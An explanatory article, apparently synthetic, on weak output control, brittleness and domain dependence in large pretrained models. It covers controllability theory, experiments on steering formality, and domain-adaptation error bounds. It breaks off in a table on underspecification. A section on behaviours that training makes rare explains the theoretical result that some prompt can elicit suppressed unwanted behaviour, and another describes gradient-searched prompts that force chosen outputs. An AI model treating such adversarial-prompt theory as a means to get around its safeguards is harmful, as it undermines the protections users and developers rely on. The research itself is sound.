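# Weak output control, brittleness and domain dependence in large pretrained models

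## What large pretrained models are and how the three failures are defined

A large pretrained model is a machine-learning model that developers train on a broad body of data and then adapt to many uses. The most familiar kind are large language models, which process text and power chat assistants such as ChatGPT, but the same method also produces models of images, speech, computer code and protein sequences. Researchers have reported three weaknesses in these models. Weak output control means that a user or developer cannot reliably set a property of the output, such as its length. Brittleness means that performance falls sharply after a change that leaves the task the same or nearly the same. Domain dependence means that performance varies with the subject, the population, the language or the source of the data.

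Much of the literature calls these systems "foundation models", a term from the Stanford University report *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021). They chose the word "foundation" because such a model is incomplete and somebody has to build on it before it is useful. They also warned that a defect in the shared model passes to every product built on it.

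### How developers make a language model

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During pretraining the model receives the beginning of a passage and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it that training can change, so that the token which really came next gets a higher probability. The developer repeats this over trillions of tokens. *The Stepwise Informativeness Assumption* (2026) gives the objective in its usual form, which comes to this when written out token by token:

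$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{k} \log p_\theta\left(X^{(i)}_k \mid X^{(i)}_{<k}\right)$$

Here θ stands for the parameters, i indexes the N token sequences in the training data, and k indexes the tokens within a sequence. The formula gives the parameters that make the training text most probable.

Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. To generate the continuation, software samples one token according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text. It repeats this until it draws an end marker or the text reaches a maximum length. Most products leave some randomness in the sampling, so the same request can produce different answers.

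A prompt is the text a user gives the model. Prompting became important with GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, because the model could often make a passable attempt at a task from a plain description in the prompt. This required no change to its parameters. Bommasani and colleagues point out that nobody had trained GPT-3 to do this or expected that it could.

Post-training turns a base model into one that follows instructions and behaves as its developer wants. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the evidence by more than a hundred independent experts, describes the main methods. Supervised fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, and the algorithm rewards those that score well. The score may come from human preferences, or from a program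 when the answer can be checked automatically, as with a sum or a piece of code. Someone other than the developer can also fine-tune the finished model later. For example, a hospital might fine-tune it on the hospital's own past letters.

Commercial developers publish little about how they divide training between pretraining and post-training, but the Allen Institute for AI has documented a full run. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) report about 47 days of base-model training for their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and about 9 days of post-training. The imbalance is far greater in tokens. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) gives 5.93 trillion tokens for pretraining the smaller, 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model and 45 billion, less than 1% of that number, for post-training the whole Olmo 3 family. Token counts are a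 crude measure of influence, since a little post-training changes a model's behaviour a great deal, but they give an idea of how few situations post-training can cover directly.

### Why trouble is plausible from the start

The pretraining objective does not refer to an answer's length, reading level or truth. Bommasani and colleagues note that it rewards predicting the next word of every document "regardless of veracity", while users may want only true or helpful text. A base model learns some connection between a stated word limit and the length of the text that follows, because the training data contain such pairs. But that connection need not be any tighter than it is in the data, and people often exceed word limits.

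The training objective also affects performance on tasks that seem unrelated to prediction. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a system trained to predict text should do better when the correct answer is probable text, even on a purely mechanical task such as deciphering a coded message, where the same rule applies whatever the message. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that GPT-4 deciphered a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a likely sentence and 13% of the time when it was an unlikely string of words. OpenAI's o1, an early model with extra training for step-by-step reasoning, still showed some of this sensitivity in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024). Both models are now old, so the numbers are dated, but the argument is of more lasting interest because it allowed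 researchers to predict where errors would occur.

Post-training can supply what pretraining leaves out, but only for the kinds of input it covers. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) shows this on a small scale. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a model to obey requirements that a short program can check, such as "at most N sentences". In one version, N was between 20 and 40 in training and between 1 and 20 in testing. That model consistently scored lower than one trained on the test range, so it had learned something narrower than "count the sentences and stop". Training on a wider range that included the test values worked as well as training on the test range, and often better.

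The same narrowness shows up across kinds of requirement. IFEval, a popular test of instruction following, draws on 25 templates, and Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench from 58 new ones. Ettinger and colleagues report that Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run), scores 86.5 on IFEval and 37.3 on IFBench. Some of that gap may reflect harder requirements, because Pyatkin and colleagues set out to write challenging ones.

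### The three failures in one example

Take an assistant that writes hospital discharge letters, which tell a patient's family doctor what happened during a stay and what should happen next.

If a doctor asks an assistant for a letter of at most 150 words and gets 240, output control has failed. Control theory has a formal version of this idea, which concerns the outputs that some allowed input could produce. If the doctor then says "shorter" and the next draft has 60 words, the assistant has cut too much. Changing a requested property too much or too little is steering miscalibration. If the draft has 150 words but omits the drug doses, the omission is a side effect, an unrequested change in another property of the output.

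Suppose the prompt "Write the discharge letter for this admission" produces a sound letter. A colleague then types "Summarise this stay for the family doctor" with the same patient notes, and the letter omits a newly prescribed blood thinner. This kind of failure, triggered by rewording the request, is an example of brittleness. The term comes from engineering, where a brittle system performs acceptably up to some limit and then fails suddenly rather than gradually.

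Finally, the model would show domain dependence if it wrote good letters in cardiology but muddled the follow-up schedule in ophthalmology, however the doctor phrased the request.

The three failures differ in how the output should respond to a change in the input. To test output control, a tester keeps the patient notes the same and changes the requested length, and the length of the letter should change accordingly. To test brittleness, the tester keeps the notes the same and rewords the request, and the substance of the letter should not change. To test domain dependence, the tester compares specialties, which involve different patients, so the correct letters differ and only their average quality should stay the same. This makes domain dependence the hardest of the three to identify. Ophthalmology letters might be worse because the training data contain few of them or because they are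 harder to write, and the gap in quality looks the same either way.

Distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, is a possible cause of these failures, though it is often confused with them. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines covariate shift as a change in p(x), the distribution of inputs x, while p(y|x), the relation of the correct output y to the input, stays the same. A standard example, used in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), is a vision model trained on daytime pictures and deployed at night. The first paper defines semantic shift as the appearance of classes that were not in the training data, while the second uses the term for labels whose meaning changes over time. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls a change in p(y|x) concept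 shift.

In the hospital, notes full of unfamiliar abbreviations would be a covariate shift. A procedure invented after the training data were collected would be a semantic shift, and a revised guideline that changes the correct advice for a known condition would be a concept shift. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) summarises the usual finding that language models cope with mild covariate shift because their training data are so broad, but that their performance can drop abruptly when the language changes or the jargon becomes highly specialised.

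Distribution shift is more complicated for large pretrained models because an input can differ from one set of training data but not another. The pretraining data may include many ophthalmology textbooks while the hospital's fine-tuning set holds only cardiology letters. The way people use a model also changes over time. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) is about the difference between the prompts a model receives after release and those in its instruction fine-tuning data. A model can also fail on a reworded request with little or no shift, if both wordings are common in the training data. A failure on a new input is therefore weak evidence about its cause.

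### The debate of 2021

The Stanford report expressed hope that broad training would make models more robust. Its best evidence came from CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on images paired with text. CLIP and ResNet50, a standard image classifier, both reached 76% accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. CLIP was 6 percentage points more accurate than ResNet50 on ImageNetV2, a related but different set of images, and 35 points more accurate on ImageNet Sketch, a set of drawings. Most earlier attempts to make classifiers robust had barely improved accuracy on these two datasets.

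"On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models" describes large pretrained models as "not a panacea" and predicts problems with spurious correlations (a classifier that recognises cows by the grass around them) and with facts that change over time. CLIP did badly on satellite images. The report also notes that GPT-3 became dramatically better at addition when the numbers were written with commas, and that small changes to a prompt's wording could have large effects.

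The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued in *Has AI found a new Foundation?* that this made the name unsuitable. They compared a real foundation to an operating system, which stores and retrieves files with essentially perfect reliability, so programmers can stop thinking about it. In contrast, they cited GPT-3's continuation of a story in which a thirsty person adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice. In GPT-3's version, the person drinks it and dies. Marcus and Davis concluded that large pretrained models can do almost anything well enough for a demonstration but very little reliably. They attributed this to the models' lack of parts that intelligence requires, such as a running record of the state of the world and reusable common-sense knowledge.

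These few striking failures of a single model show that such failures happen, but they are weak evidence of how often they happen or whether a better model would share them. Some of the specific complaints are also out of date. Marcus and Davis called the models "lousy at arithmetic", but by 2025 reasoning systems were solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The general complaint remains more accurate. The same report calls current abilities "jagged" and says leading systems still struggle to count the objects in an image and can give inconsistent outputs for identical or similar inputs.

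Marcus and Davis also quoted Jitendra Malik, a computer-vision researcher at Berkeley, who had called the models "castles in the air" at Stanford's workshop. Malik (2021), in *Response on "Foundation Models"*, calls the castles "quite useful" but objects that they float, because the models learn language without perceiving or acting in a physical world. His objection is about this lack of grounding, though people tend to read the phrase as a verdict on reliability. A model could give the same answer however a question was worded and still lack that grounding. Bommasani and Liang (2021), in *Reflections on Foundation Models*, replied that developers can ground models in images, video and other data, and conceded that existing models "provide shaky foundations in significant ways". By then neither side disputed that the models of 2021 were unreliable, but they disagreed about whether that would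 last.

### Three readings of the same failures

One answer is that the weaknesses are inherent in learning from data. A statistical learner picks up the regularities of its sample, and nothing guarantees its results outside that sample. On this view, more data extends the range the sample covers but never removes its limits. Marcus and Davis take a similar position and quote the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who asks what principle would let foundation models get around the theoretical limits of data-centric methods.

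Another answer is that the weaknesses shrink as models improve. Steinhardt (2021), in *On The Risks of Emergent Behavior in Foundation Models*, argued that such systems can change quickly because of emergence, the appearance of abilities that nobody built in. This is a reason not to assume that one year's failures will persist into the next. In the Olmo family, for example, the previous generation's 32-billion-parameter instruction model scores 36.4 on IFBench, and the Olmo 3.1 reasoning model of the same size scores 68.1. However, the Allen Institute for AI built both the models and the test, and published training material for the skill along with the test, so some of the gain may come from targeted training.

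Bad measurement may also produce part of the reported weakness. If the assistant writes a letter of exactly 150 words and puts "Here is the letter you asked for" on top, a program that counts every word records a failure. For this sort of reason, Pyatkin and colleagues report both a strict score and a loose one that ignores first and last lines and some formatting. Conversely, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap" in which test results often overstate practical usefulness, partly because some models' training data included the test questions.

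Each reading can be right about some of the failures, but their predictions differ. If better models fix the failures, a gap should narrow when a better model takes the same test, whereas a gap caused by the scoring should narrow when the same model is scored differently. Any gap that remains after both changes may be inherent, although a later model could still remove it.

Each kind of evidence can settle only some questions, however well a study is done. A formal result can prove that a failure must occur, but only for systems that meet its assumptions. Steering experiments measure how closely an output follows a request, but only for the properties that researchers chose to test. An experiment that changes only the wording of a task can show that wording causes a drop in score, but not how often real users write that way. Comparisons across domains find gaps in performance more easily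 than they explain them. Repeated runs of agents, which are models that act over many steps with tools such as a browser or a database, can reveal inconsistency that a single run would miss. Records from deployed systems document failures that affected real people, but usually don't include how many times nothing went wrong.

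## Formal results on which outputs a user can reach

Control theory, a branch of engineering mathematics, studies how far inputs can push a system towards a desired state. An engineer designing an autopilot, for example, first checks that the controls can bring the aircraft to the required altitude, and then works out how to use them. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) surveys a growing literature that treats language models in the same way, with a prompt, an edit to the parameters or a change to the model's internal state as the input.

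Much of the literature on output control looks for better inputs without first establishing which outputs a user can obtain. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that estimates this set of outputs. The method needs only the model's replies, so it also works on a model whose parameters are secret.

### A conversation as a control system

Take the doctor who wants a discharge letter of a certain length. The text before the doctor's request is the starting state, x₀. Each message from the doctor is an input u, and each reply from the model is a new state x:

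$$x_t = \phi(x_{t-1},\dots,x_0;\,u_{t-1},\dots,u_0), \qquad y_t = h(x_t)$$

Here t counts the turns of the conversation, and φ is the model together with its sampling settings. The readout h turns a reply into a measured value y. To measure length, h can be a program that counts words. To measure formality, Cheng and colleagues use a second neural network that scores text from 0 to 1. All the results are about y, so an error in the readout becomes an error in the result.

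The reachable set contains every value of y that some sequence of inputs can produce from one starting state after t turns:

$$\mathcal{R}(x_0,\mathcal{U},t)=\{y : \text{some } u_0,\dots,u_{t-1}\in\mathcal{U} \text{ give } y_t=y\}$$

If the doctor can get letters of 60, 150 or 240 words but never one of 100, then 100 lies outside the reachable set.

An earlier conversation might change which outputs the doctor can get. A system is controllable on a set of values if every starting state can reach all of them. Cheng and colleagues relax this requirement by defining the α-controllable set as the values that are each reachable from at least a share 1 − α of starting states. Their illustration uses four openings (a blank one, "Hi", "Hello" and "Hey") and requests for sentences of length 1 to 10. Suppose that exactly three of the four openings can reach each of the lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8, and fewer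 can reach any other length. Those four lengths then form the controllable set for α = 0.25, even if the three openings differ from one length to another.

Two compromises make these definitions measurable. A reply is a finite string of tokens, so a model's replies cannot have every possible formality score between 0 and 1. The method therefore divides the range into N bins and accepts scores close to the target. Testers also cannot try every input, so they sample inputs from a chosen distribution, such as "Write a letter of n words" with n picked at random.

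### How many conversations the estimate needs

Start with a single starting state, and suppose that at least a share p of the replies falls in a certain bin. One random conversation misses that bin with probability at most 1 − p, and m independent conversations all miss it with probability at most (1 − p)^m. With N such bins, the chance of missing at least one is at most N(1 − p)^m. Requiring this to be no larger than a chosen error rate δ_R, and solving for m, gives the first bound:

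$$m \ge \max\left(N,\ \frac{\log(\delta_R/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right)$$

The N appears on its own because m conversations cannot fill more than m bins.

The tester then repeats the procedure from k random starting states and keeps only the values that turned up from all of them. A value that fewer than 1 − α of starting states can reach should survive all k rounds with probability below (1 − α)^k. Cheng and colleagues combine this with Markov's inequality, a standard limit on how often a quantity can greatly exceed its average, to get the second bound:

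$$k \ge \frac{\log(\varepsilon\,\delta_C)}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

The number ε limits the total weight of the values that the estimate wrongly includes, and δ_C is the permitted chance of exceeding that limit. The confidence in the whole estimate is (1 − δ_C)(1 − δ_R)^k. Neither formula contains the model's size or architecture.

Suppose the hospital divides letter lengths into ten bands of 50 words, so N = 10, and sets p = 0.05 and δ_R = 0.0005. The first formula gives log(0.00005)/log(0.95) ≈ 193.1, so the tester needs 194 conversations for each starting state. With ε = δ_C = 0.05 and α = 0.1, the second formula gives log(0.0025)/log(0.9) ≈ 56.9, so the tester needs 57 starting states. The total is 57 × 194 = 11,058 conversations, and the overall confidence is 0.95 × 0.9995^57 ≈ 92%.

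An error rate of 0.0005 looks excessively strict, since 0.05 is the usual choice in statistics. But the final estimate combines 57 sets, and the guarantee holds only if all of them are right. If each has a 95% chance of being right, the chance that all 57 are is 0.95^57, about 5%. The stricter setting costs less than twice as many conversations:

| δ_R for each starting state | Conversations per starting state | Total for 57 starting states | Overall confidence |
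|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 104 | 5,928 | 5% |
| 0.005 | 149 | 8,493 | 71% |
| 0.0005 | 194 | 11,058 | 92% |

The first bound ensures that the estimate includes every common value, but the estimate can also include rare ones. For example, a length band that receives 2% of the replies has about a 98% chance of appearing at least once in 194 conversations. But the proof of the second bound assumes that each of the 57 sets is accurate, so 92% somewhat overstates the protection against wrongly included values.

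The estimate can also leave out values that belong in the controllable set, although Cheng and colleagues state that it never does. It keeps only values found from all 57 sampled starting states, whereas a value belongs in the set if at least 90% of starting states can reach it. If 95% can reach a value, it belongs in the set but has only about a 5% chance of being kept. A few starting states that cannot reach a value can therefore lead to a result of "not fully controllable".

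The first bound held in a practical check. Cheng and colleagues collected 10,000 replies from Gemma3-4B, a small open-weight model from Google, as a stand-in for its true behaviour, and ran their estimate 200 times. The formula required 104 samples, but about 40 would have been enough.

### Experiments on text

The main experiment used three open-weight models with 3 to 4 billion parameters: SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B. Each had to write a "story", often a single sentence, at a level of formality drawn at random between 0% and 100%. If the reply missed that level, the model received an automatic message with the requested level, the level it had produced, and whether the reply was too formal or too informal. The starting states were conversation openings unrelated to formality, written by another model.

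Without examples, none of the three models was fully controllable within five turns, and all of them tended to produce formal text. The researchers then added five sample sentences with their formality levels to the first message. With these examples, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B covered the whole formality range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B did not. One turn with examples also gave wider coverage than five turns of feedback without them for Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, but narrower coverage for SmolLM3-3B.

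Feedback produced a lot of overshooting, a form of steering miscalibration. It worked well in one conversation with Qwen3-4B, where the target was 25.65% and the score rose from 12.27% on the first reply to 25.24% on the second. In another, the target was 96.31%, and the model scored 99.72%, then 99.64%, 99.62% and 99.64%. Its last few replies all told the reader to proceed to a "designated location" immediately, in slightly different words. These scores count as successes because they are within the experiment's tolerance of 0.1, but the corrections brought the model hardly any closer to the target.

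Cheng and colleagues also compared Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, without examples. Coverage of the formality range rose steadily with model size. The match between request and result improved most among the smallest models and then levelled off. The 14-billion-parameter model still missed the requested level by about 0.25 on average. Random output would miss by about 0.33, and always writing at a formality of exactly 0.5 would miss by 0.25. The larger models' output did correlate with the request, but their average error was no better than if they had always written at 0.5. The paper's text gives five turns for this comparison and the chart's caption gives one, so it is unclear how much feedback the models had received. Qwen3-4B with five examples had a typical error of 0.09, so on this task adding examples helped more than using a larger model.

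Success on one task did not reliably predict success on another. Gemma3-4B did well on formality but did not achieve full coverage when asked to write an even or an odd number. SmolLM3-3B wrote the requested kind of number almost every time on average, but it was not controllable on that task either because the result depended on the starting state, which a single accuracy figure would not show.

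The models did worst when the researchers requested sentences with a given average word length, between 2 and 10 letters. Gemma3-4B covered 61% of the range, SmolLM3-3B 18% and Qwen3-4B 7%. Qwen3-4B often fell back on stock sentences such as the one about the quick brown fox. Too few samples may explain part of the shortfall, though hardly the large gap between Gemma3-4B and the other two. At a tolerance of 0.1 the range has 80 bins, so even a model that met every request would put only 1.25% of its replies in each. That is below the experiment's threshold p of 5%, so the bound does not guarantee that the sampling would have found all the bins.

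### Experiments on images

Cheng and colleagues asked image models for 0 to 20 objects of one kind on a white background, across 80 kinds of object, and counted the results with an object detector. The best model, a version of FLUX, was off by 3.52 objects in the median case, though its counts rose with the requested number (correlation above 0.9). When the prompt specified a position (the centre or one of the four corners), the models tended to put the object in the centre regardless. The FLUX model could produce all five positions, but it often put the object in the wrong one.

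In the test of colour saturation, FLUX and another model, SDXL, produced images across the whole range, but the correlation between requested and actual saturation was below 0.1. The paper's main text concludes that saturation "is not controllable", while a caption describes the same two models as "theoretically controllable". The caption follows the formal definition. The controllable set contains the values that appear, regardless of which request produced them, so a model that picked saturation at random would also count as controllable.

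### What "unreachable" means here

The formal definition of the reachable set covers every possible input, but the experiments cover only those the tester is likely to draw. When a value is missing from the estimate, the tester can conclude only that it makes up less than a share p of the results under those prompts. With p = 0.05, the value could still appear in one reply in 25. Lowering p to 0.001 in the hospital example would raise the number of conversations per starting state from 194 to 9,899, and the total to more than half a million.

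The choice of prompts matters just as much. Every formality request in the experiment gave a percentage, but few people who want a casual message would ask for one that way, for example by requesting 12% formality. A request to write as if to an old friend might work better. Cheng and colleagues say that their guarantee does not carry over to a different distribution of prompts, readout or set of starting states. They regard their tasks as simpler than real applications, which seems right for even and odd numbers but more doubtful for formality, where the model has to match the scale of a scoring network it cannot see. For example, a sentence about a woman who "checked her ticket" and boarded a train scored 64%, and one in which she "presented her ticket" and took a seat scored 76%.

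The largest language model in these experiments had 14 billion parameters, and the experiments tested none of the leading commercial models of 2026. Control improved with size, so larger models would probably cover more of each range. It is harder to predict whether they would also hit the requested value, because improvement on that measure had already begun to level off for formality.

### Prompts that force a chosen token

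An earlier line of work searches for the best possible prompt instead of sampling typical ones. In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) searched for a short prompt that, placed before a given passage, would make a chosen target token the model's most probable next token. They turned off random sampling, so each prompt always gave the same result. For prompts of four or more tokens, the search used gradients, which show how a small change in the input affects the output probabilities. Computing gradients requires access to the model's parameters.

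For more than 97% of 5,000 Wikipedia passages of 8 to 32 tokens, a prompt of at most ten tokens could make the model produce the token that came next in the original text. This held for all three models tested, Falcon-7b, Llama-7b and Falcon-40b. The 75 tokens that already had the highest probability were reachable at least 85% of the time. For targets drawn from the whole vocabulary, from the most to the least likely, the figure for Falcon-7b fell to 46%. Some of the least likely tokens nevertheless became the most likely with a prompt of four tokens or fewer.

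These percentages are lower bounds, since a failed search does not prove that no working prompt exists. All three models are old, and each test concerned a single token.

Bhargava and colleagues also proved a limit in the opposite direction, for self-attention, the component of a language model that moves information between tokens. It gives each token a new vector, a weighted average of vectors computed from the tokens it can draw on. Part of that average comes from the fixed passage and part from the prompt. If the passage's part points away from the desired result, the prompt's part has to cancel the deviation, and each prompt token can contribute only so much. For a prompt of L tokens, the desired result is unreachable if, for any token i of the passage,

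$$\left\lVert Y^{\max,\,i}_{x,\perp}\right\rVert > L\,\gamma_i$$

The left side is the size of the deviation when there is no prompt. The number γ_i depends on the passage, the maximum size of the token vectors and how strongly the layer's parameters can stretch them. The right side grows with L, so longer prompts can reach more outputs. However, the theorem covers only a single self-attention layer, and a real model stacks many of these with other components between them, so the theorem does not identify any sentence that a whole model cannot produce.

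*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proved that whole models built like GPT-3 are almost always surjective, meaning that some input produces each possible output. The proof relies on a common design in which each layer rescales its input to a limited size, computes something from the rescaled input and adds the result to the original input. Because the added part has a maximum size, it can shift the input only a limited distance and cannot put any region of the output space out of reach. "Almost always" means for all parameter values except a set of measure zero, so no realistic training procedure would be expected to produce an exception.

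This result proves only that such an input exists, and Jiang and Haghtalab point out that finding it may take an infeasible amount of computation. Their functions also take arbitrary lists of numbers as input, while a typed prompt can supply only the lists that represent tokens.

Counting shows how much that restriction can matter. Without random sampling, each prompt gives one output. Falcon's vocabulary has 65,536 tokens, so there are 65,536^10 prompts of ten tokens but 65,536^100 possible texts of a hundred tokens. Ten-token prompts can therefore produce at most a tiny fraction of those texts word for word. This does not prevent the user from controlling a property such as length, because an enormous number of texts have the same length.

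Another approach is to exclude nonsensical text from the analysis. According to *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025), Soatto and colleagues proved in 2023 that language models are controllable "in the space of meanings", under idealised assumptions that include a well-trained model. Bhargava and colleagues objected that this restriction leaves out the unusual inputs and outputs that a practical theory has to handle.

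### Behaviours that training makes rare

Developers also use post-training to prevent some outputs, and here reachability is a problem. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, describe a model's output as a mixture of two sources of text:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+$$

P₋ is a source that shows the unwanted behaviour, P₊ is one that does not, and α is now the weight of P₋ before any prompt. Training can make α very small. The main theorem is that, if α is above zero and the two sources differ enough, some prompt makes the model behave almost entirely like P₋. The prompt length guaranteed to be enough grows with the logarithm of 1/α, so reducing α from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the part of the length that depends on α.

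The mixture formula assumes very little, because any probability distribution can be split into a mixture. The theory's main assumptions are that the unwanted source behaves badly after every prompt and that it stays distinguishable from the other source by at least a fixed amount, however long the text becomes. The theory also requires a true score for every sentence on a scale from bad to good, and its guarantee applies to the next sentence the model writes, not to a long answer. A language model usually gives every token some tiny probability, but this is not enough to meet these conditions.

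Wolf and colleagues found behaviour consistent with the theory in Llama 2 13B, a 2023 model. They could not extract the two sources from a real model, so they used separately fine-tuned models instead. It is still unclear whether the mixture describes current models well. The theorem also doesn't account for any separate program that checks a model's answers before the user sees them.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) works out the highest reward that alignment can achieve for a given departure from the original model, assuming an ideal measure of reward. In its experiments on safety and summarisation, a simple method called best-of-N, which generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score, comes close to that limit. Wolf and colleagues had proved that, under their assumptions, best-of-N lengthens the prompt needed to bring out a rare behaviour but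 does not make such a prompt impossible. A method can thus be nearly optimal on average and still fail on inputs chosen to make it fail.

### Why a reachable output can still be hard to obtain

For almost any likely token, some prompt can produce it, yet users cannot reliably set the formality of a sentence. These claims are compatible because they describe different properties of the same function. If g(u) is the formality of the reply when the user requests formality u, then full coverage means that g(u) takes every value between 0 and 1 as u varies, while reliable control means that g(u) is close to u. The function g(u) = 1 − u has full coverage, but a request for 0.9 gives 0.1, and the average error is 0.5, which is worse than random output.

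A user could learn to correct for an inversion like that by asking for the opposite. In the saturation results, the request had almost no linear relation to the outcome, so there is no such simple correction to learn. For several of the text tasks, the correction changed with the starting state, which also makes it hard to learn.

The search by Bhargava and colleagues also had advantages that a person typing a prompt lacks: access to the model's parameters, an exact target, a fixed passage and the freedom to use prompts that made no sense as language. A doctor who wants a 150-word letter writes an ordinary sentence and has no list of the tokens that would make up a suitable one. Even a prompt that forced the first token would not determine the letter's length.

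The two findings may have a common cause. If four extra tokens can make the least likely continuation the most likely, the model's probabilities depend heavily on the exact input. This sensitivity lets a search algorithm reach more outputs, and it could make the result less predictable for someone who casually changes a few words. But the search picks out rare token strings with extreme effects from an enormous number of candidates, so its success does not show how much an ordinary rewording would change the output.

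## Formal results on error away from the training data

A model that answers cardiology questions well may still answer ophthalmology questions poorly. Learning theory has studied this problem mainly for classifiers, which are models that choose a label for each input. The best-known result is an upper bound on a classifier's error on data that differ from its training data.

### A limit on error in a new domain

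Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved this result in 2010 for classifiers that answer yes or no. The training examples come from a source distribution S, and someone later uses the classifier on a target distribution T. For every classifier h in a chosen class H,

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,d(S,T) + \lambda$$

Here ε_S(h) and ε_T(h) are the shares of wrong answers on the source and the target. The divergence d measures how differently pairs of classifiers can behave on the two distributions, and λ is the smallest total error that a single classifier in the class can achieve on both:

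$$d(S,T)=2\sup_{h_1,h_2\in H}\Big|\Pr_S[h_1\ne h_2]-\Pr_T[h_1\ne h_2]\Big|,\qquad \lambda=\min_{h'\in H}\big[\varepsilon_S(h')+\varepsilon_T(h')\big]$$

*KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) gives the bound without the half, because it also leaves the 2 out of the divergence.

Suppose a hospital trains a classifier on cardiology notes to flag patients who need urgent follow-up, then uses it on ophthalmology notes. The classifier is wrong on 5% of cardiology notes. Half the divergence is 0.20, so the rate at which any two classifiers disagree differs by at most 20 percentage points between the departments. Some classifier in the class has error rates in the two departments that add to 2%. The bound is 0.05 + 0.20 + 0.02 = 0.27, so the hospital's classifier is wrong on at most 27% of ophthalmology notes.

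The proof uses h*, the classifier with the smallest total error across heart and eye patients. When the hospital's classifier is wrong on an eye patient, either h* is also wrong or the two disagree. They disagree on eye patients at most 20 points more often than on heart patients. On heart patients they disagree only when one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate is at most 5% plus h*'s error on those patients. Since h*'s errors on the two groups total 2%, the hospital's classifier is wrong on at most 20% + 5% + 2% = 27% of eye patients.

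The last two terms of the bound correspond roughly to different kinds of distribution shift. Unfamiliar abbreviations in the notes can raise the divergence, while a different rule for who counts as urgent can raise λ. If λ is large, no classifier in the class does well in both departments, and *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) quotes Ben-David's conclusion that one cannot then hope for a good result on the target by training on the source alone. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) concludes from the bound that a classifier transfers less well when the two terms are larger. Larger terms only weaken the guarantee, however, and the actual error could be 0.03 even when the bound is 0.90.

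### Why the bound is hard to apply to a large pretrained model

Estimating the divergence requires samples from both distributions, but no labelled ophthalmology notes. *Transferability in Deep Learning* (2022) describes the usual method, which is to train another classifier to tell the two sets of samples apart. The more easily it separates them, the larger the divergence. The hospital has plenty of target data, but developers of commercial models rarely release their pretraining data, so it has no source samples. Estimating λ is harder still, because it depends on the correct labels in both domains, and the 2020 survey treats it as a term that nobody can estimate.

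Having the pretraining data would not solve the problem, because it covers almost every subject and the average error on it is a poor guide to the error on any one of them. If ophthalmology made up 0.1% of the text, getting all of the ophthalmology wrong would raise a model's average error by at most 0.1 percentage points.

The bound can also be too loose to be useful for large, flexible models. *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations* (2020) explains that the bound's tightness depends on the class of classifiers H. Suppose H contains one classifier that answers "yes" to every eye note and "no" to every heart note, and another that always answers "no". The two never disagree in cardiology and always disagree in ophthalmology, so half the divergence is 1. The bound then allows an error of 100%, so it gives no information. This is the likely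 case for a large neural network, which can easily tell the two kinds of notes apart.

Researchers have found tighter versions of the bound. One, the disparity discrepancy, fixes one of the two compared classifiers as the one the developer trained. Another restricts H to classifiers that have low source error and whose internal features look similar in both domains. Theorists have also extended the bound beyond yes-or-no answers to some other measures of error. All of these versions still require samples from the source, and none was designed for a model that writes letters.

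### Many models that fit the same data

The bound is the same for every classifier with a 5% error in cardiology, although one might be wrong on 6% of ophthalmology notes and another on 25%. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, argue that this kind of ambiguity is common. They call a training procedure underspecified if it could return many models that do equally well on new data from the training distribution, so a test on such data, however large, cannot distinguish between them.

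Their simplest example is an epidemic. In a standard model of infection, cases at first grow at a rate of β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the number of days a person is infectious. Suppose early data show a growth rate of 0.2 per day. A β of 1.2 with a D of 1 (1.2 − 1/1 = 0.2) and a β of 0.3 with a D of 10 (0.3 − 1/10 = 0.2) fit the data equally well. But the model predicts that about 1.5% of the population is infected at the peak in the first case and about 30% in the second. The two forecasts can't be told apart from the early data, so which one a fitting program produces depends on arbitrary details such as its starting value for D.

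A neural network has far more parameters than this, and its training starts from random numbers. D'Amour and colleagues therefore trained the same model repeatedly, changing little except the random seed, which determines those numbers. They used 50 copies of ResNet-50, the image classifier mentioned earlier, and 30 copies of BiT, a larger model. All the BiT copies shared the same pretraining and differed only in how fine-tuning began.

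| | ResNet-50: mean accuracy | ResNet-50: standard deviation | BiT: mean accuracy | BiT: standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet photographs | 75.9% | 0.1 points | 86.2% | 0.1 points |
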